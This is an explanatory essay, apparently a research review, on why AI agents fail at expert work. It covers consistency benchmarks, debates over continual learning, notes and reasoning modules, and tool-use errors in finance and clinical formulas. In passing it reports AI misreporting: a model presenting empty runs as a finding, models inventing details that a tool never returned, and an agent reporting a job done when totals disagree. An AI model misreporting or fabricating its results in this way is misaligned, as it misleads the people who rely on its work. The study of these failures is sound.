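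Some parts of a task are harder than others. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 requests from professionals about complete workbooks and data files. An answer had to meet every criterion on its rubric, about 11 on average, and the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, did so in 38.3% of attempts. If each rubric had 11 independent and equally hard criteria, the model would be meeting each one about 92% of the time. In one published failure, on a question about rents, Muse Spark 1.3 left out the three tenancies that qualified only through a break clause, because they were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. This looks quite different from a run of small random slips, and rerunning the task would help only if the model opened that tab.

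### Humanity's First Exam

Expert tasks mix so many abilities that it is hard to tell inconsistency from difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) therefore uses easy tasks. It contains 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that change the names, layout or details but keep the same logic. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

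The team ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without search, code or other tools. Its main measure is stricter than ordinary pass^4, because it covers the whole family:

$$\text{family pass\textasciicircum}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

Here c_j is the number of correct runs on prompt j. The product estimates the probability that 16 attempts, four on each prompt, all succeed.

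| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

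The top five models score 96% to 98% on single attempts but average 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family have to succeed. None of them gets all 16 attempts wrong in any family.

GPT-6.2 Astra is hardly erratic, though. If its errors fell at random, it would get four in a row right about 91% of the time, but it does so 97.5% of the time because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it fails almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half came from prompts with mixed results, which are the only ones where a retry can help.

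A stable failure on one prompt usually doesn't mean that the model lacks the skill. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families of four prompts with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three in every run. Small changes in detail evidently affect a model more than they would a person. Different models also fail on the same details, so a second model doesn't provide a fully independent second opinion. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three prompts together produced 11.

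About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families, which are more relevant to an accounting firm. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The five-year depreciation schedule in the running example is the same kind of mistake.

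Extra reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps a lot on symbolic tasks but very little on visual ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. Its score on mathematical and algorithmic prompts rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision prompts rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from more effort.

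The human baseline is lower than the benchmark's name suggests. Four people attempted each original prompt with pen and paper, and they answered 90.8% of the prompts in the final test correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single attempt. The team had raised the human score by removing every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before the removal, human accuracy was 80.3%. Nobody tried the variants or repeated a prompt, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. People did worst on the reasoning and mathematics prompts and best on the pictures, while the models did the reverse.

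The prompts are also not a fair sample of easy questions, because the team kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and applied a similar filter to the variants. Scores on everyday questions would surely be higher. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the newer models still have weaknesses first found in older ones. Those weaknesses are shrinking fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team didn't use as a filter, had a family score of 54.2%, and its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 83.4% and 92.4%.

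### Consistency over two years of models

On longer tasks with tools, progress looks slower. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran five times on each of 165 research questions from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team discarded the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because they contained errors.

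Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, the team divided reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. It measured the consistency of outcomes as

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t),$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of successful runs on task t. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the others scores 1. One that solves every task in three runs out of five has the same accuracy and scores 0.04.

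Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, even though the team turned off random token selection wherever a model allowed it. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can still change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which the team calls a "what but not when" pattern. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when the user rephrased the request.

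This is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring steadier behavior, but the consistency score makes the trend look worse than it is. A task that a model never solves counts as perfectly consistent. If a better model solves it in four runs out of five, the task's score drops from 1 to 0.36, though any user would prefer the better model. As models improve, they begin to solve new tasks some of the time, so the average score can stay flat while the number of tasks they solve in every run grows. Pass^k avoids this problem because a task that the model never solves scores zero.

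Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. They agree that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but write that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6, and each benchmark used a single harness, so their trend is not a forecast for late 2026. Even so, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its work and still be unfit to issue refunds alone.

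### Which extension could reach which error

Models make errors in expert work for several reasons besides inconsistency, and tools, notes and training don't address all of them equally well. The table sorts the errors by cause, using the firm's depreciation schedule as the example.

| Cause | Example | What could reach it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know a new accounting standard | Search, or further training until the standard changes again |
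| Faulty execution | It knows the method but divides wrongly or skips a row | A calculator or code |
| Missing local context | It doesn't know the firm's eight-year rule | Retrieval from the firm's files, stored notes, a question to the bookkeeper |
| Inconsistency | It applies the rule on Monday and not on Tuesday | A fixed procedure in code, a checker with retries, further training |
| Poor judgment | It spreads the cost over eight years although the firm plans to scrap the machine in three | Training on experts' decisions, to some extent notes with worked cases |
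| Failure to check | The total disagrees with the ledger and the model reports the job as done | A checker, a second agent, training to verify |

Gaps in knowledge and errors in execution are the easiest failures to fix, because a program can fetch or compute the right answer. Missing local context is harder to fix. The workbooks in *GDP.xlsx* show how much of this context nobody writes down in one place, such as which tab is out of date, which total the finance department trusts, and what a strikethrough means. Search can't find a rule that only a colleague knows. An agent can learn the rule by asking or being corrected, but it then needs notes or training to retain it.

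One simple remedy for inconsistency is to run the task several times and take the majority answer. With two possible answers and independent runs, a majority vote among three runs raises an 80% success rate to about 90%, but lowers a 20% success rate to about 10%. Voting therefore makes the model more consistent whether it is usually right or usually wrong. It doesn't help with prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong every time, and it's hard to apply to a report because no two runs produce the same text.

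Tools help least with judgment. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had plenty of tools and still presented empty runs as a finding. Models might learn judgment better from examples of expert decisions, through training or notes, provided that somebody collects the examples and the experts agree.

When models don't check their work, their other errors reach the final result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, most often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An independent judge reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors. Restoring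 the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because an agent with the same bad plan would carry it out again.

These figures exaggerate how often agents ignore warnings because the sample contains only failures. Runs where an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered would mostly have succeeded. The study suggests that many failing agents already have the information they need, so giving them another search engine wouldn't help. Asking the model to reconsider can't safely replace an outside check because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out, it can also make correct answers wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but on GAIA were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

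Many errors have more than one cause. A note about the eight-year rule corrects the $9,600 schedule, but it doesn't teach the model to ask about other rules nobody has mentioned.

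## Why do some researchers expect these extensions to close the gap, and others not?

Researchers disagree about what would get a model to notice and ask about a firm's unwritten rules. Some think reasoning needs a separate mechanism, which may have to come from outside the model. Others think models need the ability to learn from work. Skeptics of both views suspect that the underlying model has poor judgment, which will also affect anything added to it.

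### Does reasoning need its own machinery?

One argument for modules comes from neuroscience. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, separate two skills. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of a language right, including its grammar and word formation. Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which also takes logic, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people think. A depreciation schedule with perfect headings and the wrong number of years is formally fine and functionally wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

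1. The human brain handles language and reasoning in separate networks. Its language areas respond when people read or speak but not when they do arithmetic, and some people who have lost almost all language can still play chess.
2. Training on next-word prediction gave models near-human grammar in English but left their reasoning and knowledge patchy.
3. The brain is a good guide to how a generally intelligent system has to work.

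Models that use language as people do will therefore need separate mechanisms for the two skills. Engineers can build these in, for example by attaching a calculator or a memory, or they can form during training. Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without this separation could in theory behave the same way, but they consider explicit separation the safest route.

The reply is that one general network may learn the division itself, and there is now good evidence that it does. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Evelina Fedorenko, a senior author of this study, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The team used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different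 answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron i, a small computing unit inside the model, the team calculated

$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}.$$

The two z terms are the neuron's outputs on the two versions of the problem. The last term measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. A neuron gets a high score only if its output differs between the two versions and the model's preference depends on that output.

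The team then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. To test whether the neurons mattered, the team replaced their outputs with those from the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, an early model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had only a rough split between language and everything else.

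The separation isn't complete. Two random selections of 0.1% would share about a tenth of a percent at most, so even an overlap of 3.0% means the domains have quite a lot in common. A smaller study of five models and ten tasks, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), found little overlap between the parts of a model that handle grammar and those that handle reasoning. Its result was messier because the parts for different grammar tasks also overlapped little, though the parts for one grammar task did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning.

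An older objection comes from *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023), which points out that separate brain mechanisms for language and thought in adults don't show that the two develop separately. If children need language to build up their reasoning, the adult brain is a poor guide to designing a machine that still has to learn.

These six models already have brain-like modules, and all of them are older and weaker than the models whose work Epoch AI would have rejected or revised. Separate mechanisms are evidently not enough for reliable expert work, a possibility Hanna and colleagues had raised before the larger study.

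The failures that Mahowald and colleagues cite are also out of date. GPT-3 couldn't reliably add three-digit numbers, but Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Much of the improvement in reasoning came from post-training. This fits the claim that next-word prediction alone wouldn't supply reasoning, but it weakens the case for building in a reasoning module. A calculator is still worth attaching because it divides correctly, which is reason enough without a theory of the brain.

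### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known argument for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Its premises are about employees rather than neurons:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, look into their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.
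2. A frozen model keeps the abilities it came with, and its users can only reword the instructions.
3. Instructions can't carry everything that practice teaches.

So a frozen model may do parts of many jobs, but it can't hold one the way an employee does. Patel illustrates the third premise by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes better instructions for the next one, so nobody ever learns to play.

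Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to clean up transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs in a session, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He gave even odds that an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that one would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

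*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) adds an economic argument. A biologist told Patel that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel agreed, but thought it would never be worth the cost to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task, when a human assistant can learn both from a few remarks.

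Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June essay, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, does much the same. Models are worse at judging their own success and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree that are shrinking. He wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, though nobody offers it as an easy feature. He also argued that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning limits AI at most useful tasks. In mid-2025, software engineering agents couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too little time for workplace experience to explain much of the difference.

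I find no conflict between Greenblatt's last point and Patel's macrophage.

An agent can be unable to complete a three-hour task and also fail to learn from six months of such tasks, and fixing either problem would make the other apparent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about the problem but expected it to be solved by about the end of 2028, because he thought AI systems would be speeding up AI research by then. In December 2025, Patel considered it very implausible that automated research would solve the problem. He asked how an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for learning, a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

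By November 2026 Patel had largely accepted it. His essay on mathematics and AI development predicts that by 2030 AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a program can check. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that missing learning abilities hold models back at work, and said of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor". He now expects this problem to be solved sooner, but he still thinks it exists, so his new forecast doesn't support the idea that today's notes and fine-tuning are enough.

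Some people at the AI companies had expected faster progress. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel made his remark about the video editor five weeks before the end of 2026. "Satisfying" is vague, but an assistant that still can't learn an editor's job doesn't meet Patel's standard.

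### Sutton and Javed's big world

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to want models that never stop learning. Their big world hypothesis holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation. An approximation that works in one situation will fail in another, and the agent can't store a good one for every situation in advance, so it has to keep updating. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning", on the grounds that "all learning is continual."

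If the hypothesis is right, a larger training set only delays the problem. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, which a program generates for training, "a big mistake", presumably because that program is also smaller than the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two still hold their view and have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

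The premise about the size of the world is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that updates have to go into the model's weights. When a tax authority changes a rule, a frozen model can read the new rule in a document. A bookkeeper also deals with a fairly small part of the world: one firm, its machines, and a few standards that change on known dates. The hypothesis matters more for work in which the situation is new, such as deciding whether an odd experimental result means anything. No document describes that situation yet, so the model has to interpret it with its existing weights.

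Developers can also replace the frozen model more often. In September 2026 Patel hosted a discussion between three researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the discussion, describes a loop behind Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours the system tests an updated version and releases it only if it has improved. The three researchers expected the time between new models to shrink from months to days and finally hours, at which point the distinction between a frozen model and a learning one would matter little.

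Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten said that a model updated for a single firm or task starts to lose its earlier general abilities after hundreds of small updates by ordinary fine-tuning. He said that reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Sutton says that this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's training algorithm. O'Neill's account suggests that those ideas weren't yet in ordinary use by September.

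### Notes and long contexts as a substitute

Other people think that the weights can stay frozen. Their approach, sometimes called prosaic continual learning, needs no theoretical breakthrough. When an agent finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that will always be in its context, such as "this client wants reports in German", and longer documentation that it can search later. The case for this approach has four premises:

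1. Models already learn from what they read in their context.
2. Most of what is special about a job fits into notes and documents.
3. Developers can train models to write and use notes well.
4. A new model arrives every few months, brings higher general ability and inherits the old notes.

If all four hold, a firm never needs its own version of the weights, so it avoids the cost of retraining whenever the developer releases a better model.

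In the training the third premise describes, one copy of the model could do a task and write notes. A fresh copy would then get the notes and a related task, and the training program would reward the combined result, minus a penalty for long notes. Some later tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.

Space is a limit, though perhaps not a severe one. Suppose a context holds C tokens, a task needs W of them, and each of n daily tasks adds m tokens of permanent notes. The notes fill the remaining space after

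$$D = \frac{C-W}{n\,m}$$

days. With a million tokens, half of them reserved for the task, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens, D is 50 days. If each task adds only 100 tokens, it is 500 days, and a new model with a longer context may well have come out by then.

In a June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asked whether a model's context window could simply hold the six months of experience that people often say a new employee needs to become worth the salary. At half a million tokens a day, about 125 working days would produce more than 62 million tokens, enough to fill over sixty one-million-token context windows. Until context windows grow that much, these systems will need a way to choose what to leave out.

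Writing useful notes is the weak point of this approach, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and how that copy will interpret the notes. In his 2025 essay, Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary had left out the reason for it. Full documentation on disk would have preserved the reason, but the agent would still have needed to look for it.

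The dispute with Patel is about how much of a job people can put into words. The eight-year rule takes one line to write down. It may be impossible to write down how to tell a macrophage from a lookalike, although a model that can view images could keep labeled examples. Bookkeeping is probably easier to put into words than playing the saxophone, so the argument for notes may hold only for some professions.

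### Byrnes on imitation and learning

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that notes and context can't replace this kind of learning even in principle. His model of a real learner is AlphaZero, a program that became expert at board games by playing against itself. Over a million games its weights changed again and again, and each change built on the ones before. The argument can be put in four steps:

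1. Real continual learning installs new ways of thinking and doesn't merely keep track of information.
2. A learner such as AlphaZero achieves this through a long series of changes to its weights.
3. A model trained to imitate such a learner, and then frozen, would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with fixed weights.
4. The computations that a frozen model can carry out on its context are far too limited for that.

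Imitation training can therefore produce a good copy of a person as they are today, but it can't copy how that person becomes an expert over twenty years. Byrnes points out that no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old specialist. He proposes putting a textbook of a wholly unfamiliar science into a model's context to test whether the model can criticize the field and extend it, and he expects the model to fail.

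He leaves open whether a system that keeps changing its weights could learn in the full sense, and he doesn't claim that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a frozen model can use its context to imitate a few weight updates, but not that it can imitate how a person changes over even a month of study.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated the objection that developers now train models by reinforcement as well as imitation. One reader replied that reinforcement doesn't turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. That seems right, because reinforcement before release still leaves the weights frozen afterwards. But reinforcement does weaken the idea that a model can only copy what people have already done.

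Recent mathematics provides another test of Byrnes's argument. If no retraining took place during the 88 hours on the Millennium Prize problem, a frozen model found something that was not in its training data. But Patel's essay also quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Byrnes's argument is about inventing new concepts, which is different from proving a hard theorem with existing ones.

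His argument may not apply to most paid work. The firm with the machines needs somebody who remembers its accounting rules and notices when they don't fit, which a frozen model with good notes might manage without devising a new theory of accounting. His argument is stronger for research jobs and for any profession in which senior people see problems differently from junior ones.

### Faults in the core model

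Skeptics argue that many errors in expert work come from poor judgment or inconsistency, as when GPT-6 Astra reported empty runs as a finding. Tools supply facts and calculations, and notes supply instructions, but the model still uses the same frozen weights to decide when to call a tool, which note applies and what a result means. If its judgment on these questions is poor, it will still make poor decisions when it has better information.

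Several researchers hold some version of this view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In the September 2026 discussion, John Schulman, another co-founder, said that each new model impresses people and then starts to seem dull after they have used it for a while. He expects this cycle to repeat more often than people think, because poor judgment still limits models in research and engineering. Beren Millidge of the company Zyphra worried that models might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world.

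Someone can doubt these extensions and still be optimistic about AI in general. Schulman also thinks that AI could surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work within three or four years. He expects better models, whereas the skeptical argument is about how much one can gain by extending a given model.

The argument is strongest against tools and notes. It fails as a general objection to continual training, because training changes the weights and could in principle improve judgment too. But it is unclear how far small updates can go. Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes how developers improve models piecemeal, gathering data for one field or building practice environments for one kind of task. People generalize much further from far less practice, and Ng suggests that continual learning from feedback may be one reason. If he is right,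 weak generalization and the inability to learn on the job may be partly the same problem, and Sutskever, who also agreed with Patel about continual learning, doesn't have to choose between the two explanations.

There is evidence against the skeptics even when a model's weights stay the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that better harnesses brought larger gains on very large software engineering tasks than its author had expected. It predicts that fairly simple improvements of this kind will make systems considerably more useful. However, a program can easily check the work on these tasks. The Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, offers some support for the skeptics. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

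### Observations that would decide between them

These positions make different predictions about an agent that does the same job for months:

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning needs built-in modules (Mahowald and colleagues' safest route) | Further training leaves reasoning errors that an outside module removes | Models without modules match models that have them |
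| Jobs require learning from practice (Patel) | An agent repeats mistakes that a colleague has corrected many times | Firms hand over whole jobs to agents that don't improve with practice |
| No model is ever finished (Sutton and Javed) | A frozen model gets worse at a job even with up-to-date documents | An old model with current documents does as well as it did at release |
| Notes and long contexts suffice | Corrections carry over to cases that the notes don't mention | Improvement stops while the notes keep growing |
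| Context can't replace changes to the weights (Byrnes) | Frozen models can't extend a field they know only from a textbook in context | A frozen model masters such a field and adds to it |
| The core model is at fault | A stronger model removes errors that survived new tools and notes | The same model becomes reliable in a better harness |

Ordinary use of AI products provides little of this evidence, because developers change the model, the harness and the memory at nearly the same time. If an assistant is better in June than in January, it may have learned from its notes, or its developer may have replaced the model. To separate these explanations, a firm would have to keep one model on one job for six months, correct it like a new employee, and count how often it needs the same correction twice.

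## Which errors do tools remove, and which do they add?

Tools are easier to evaluate than learning on the job because a researcher can run the same frozen model with and without them on the same day. Search replaces recalled facts with looked-up ones, and a calculator or code interpreter replaces the model's arithmetic with exact computation.

Exact computation helps with medical formulas. In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary language model with a chatbot that passed its calculations to tested programs. On questions written in full sentences, calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 86.4%. The chatbot still got about 14% of answers wrong, for reasons other than arithmetic.

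A larger experiment indicates that remembering clinical formulas and finding their inputs cause more errors than arithmetic does. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 1,100 cases that call for one of 55 clinical formulas or scores. Given the patient's note, the formula and the correct inputs, the model got 83.5% right when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5% when it wrote a short program for a computer to run. The program-writing version got 44.7%, 46 points lower, when it had only the note and had to remember the formula and find the inputs.

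Most of the 46 points may come from giving the model the formula. For 440 of the cases, the team had hand-written functions that already contained the formula. When the same model picked the inputs for these functions out of the note, it got 97.5% of these cases right, compared with 57.6% when it had to recall the formula. But a function also shows the model which values to look for, and these 440 cases include no point-based scores, where choosing the inputs probably takes more judgment. The extra tool can also lower a small model's score. Mistral-7B scored 7.6 points lower when it wrote programs than when it did the calculations itself.

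### Where a tool call can go wrong

A tool call can fail at several stages, and the later failures are harder to see in the finished work. The table's example is the firm's depreciation schedule, where the correct annual charge is $5,400.

| Stage | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The model answers from memory, or calls a tool it doesn't need | It never opens the accounting manual |
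| Choosing the tool | It picks one that can't supply the answer | It searches the web for the firm's private rule |
| Filling in the request | It supplies wrong or incomplete inputs | It asks the calculator for 48,000 / 5 |
| Judging the result | It accepts a wrong result or rejects a right one | It trusts a page from an outdated manual |
| Using the result | It drops, alters or overinterprets what came back | It receives 5,400 and still writes 9,600 |

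Recent tests suggest that the hardest part of using tools comes after choosing one. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* covers five agents on 427 tasks that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside programs. Giving the agents only the right tools for each task improved scores modestly, but they still stopped partway, filled in tool requests badly and misused the information they found. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models with disturbances at four points, from the user's wording to the tool's output, and disturbing the output did the most damage.

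### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a paper from a July workshop, labels each failure by type because a low score on a tool-use test doesn't show which stage failed. The benchmark has 200 tasks in each of five fields: finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks need a tool and 50 are control tasks that the model should answer directly, such as explaining a concept.

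The tasks that need a tool contain a trap. The simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, for example a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. A model that answers $180 has evidently not used the result. Soni distinguishes four failures:

- Tool-skip: the model doesn't make a valid call when it needs one.
- Result-ignore: it calls the tool but doesn't use the value that comes back.
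- Output-fabrication: it calls the tool and adds invented details, such as a date that the tool never returned.
- Unnecessary tool use: it calls a tool on a control task.

A fixed program and two language models labeled each run, and the majority label counted. Clean tool use means that the model called the tool and reported its result faithfully. On the 750 tasks that need a tool, the clean, skipped, ignored and fabricated shares add up to 100%. Here are eight of the 19 models:

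| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary calls (control tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
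| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 scored highest, though its lead over the next two models was within or close to the margin of error. The 19 models averaged 75%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored results more often.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have nearly the same score but need different fixes. After calling the tool, Qwen3.6-27B mishandled about 1% of the results, while GPT-5.4-Mini mishandled almost 8%. If a harness forced a call on every task that needs one, and the skipped tasks are no harder than the others, Qwen3.6-27B would reach about 99% and GPT-5.4-Mini about 92%. But the harness would need a way to identify those tasks. The two Llama models called tools on most of the control tasks, where the benchmark counts any call as a failure, and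 passed almost none of them.

Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the tasks that didn't need one, yet oddly was scored as skipping the tool on 21% of those that did. This may be because Soni told both language-model judges to count a call to the wrong tool as a skip, so the reported skips probably include some calls to the wrong tool.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Among the 17 models other than the Llamas, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, according to the fixed program's labels. Models have read many share prices and earnings ratios in training, so they may report a remembered number instead of the new one. In the finance prompt, Soni had told the models to report the tool's value even if it contradicted their memory.

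These tests use single questions with invented data, and none of the models is from the GPT-6 generation, so the rates are probably too high for late 2026. The results still matter for the claim that search fixes missing knowledge, because search only helps if the model runs it and then accepts the result.

### The right formula with the wrong inputs

A calculator can work perfectly and still produce a harmful answer. Doctors use the Cockcroft-Gault formula to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and they lower the doses of some drugs when the rate is low. With age a in years, weight w in kilograms and blood creatinine s in milligrams per deciliter, the rate in milliliters per minute is

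$$C = \frac{(140-a)\,w}{72\,s} \times 0.85 \text{ (for women)}.$$

Suppose a patient's note describes a 70-year-old woman who is 160 cm tall, weighs 100 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2. The model finds the formula, takes all the numbers from the note and sends the calculator

$$\frac{(140-70)\times 100}{72\times 1.2}\times 0.85 \approx 69.$$

Every number in the request is true. But fat produces little creatinine, so using the full weight of a patient with obesity tends to overstate how well the kidneys work. A common practice is to use an adjusted weight, which is the ideal weight for the patient's height plus 40% of the excess:

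| Weight used | Kilograms | Estimated clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 100.0 | 69 |
| Ideal | 52.4 | 36 |
| Adjusted | 71.4 | 49 |

If the drug requires a lower dose when the result is below 60, the model's answer of 69 leads to the full dose, while the adjusted answer of 49 leads to the lower one. Repeating the calculation or checking it with a second calculator would give 69 again.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues saw models make errors of this kind. One model used ideal weight in this formula when the case required a different weight, and another entered a patient's heart rate as the breathing rate. Experts don't always agree on the convention. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, programmed the formula from its original source and reproduced only 51% of a medical benchmark's answers, because the benchmark selects which weight to use by body-mass index. The model has to use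 the convention its user follows, as with the firm's eight-year rule.

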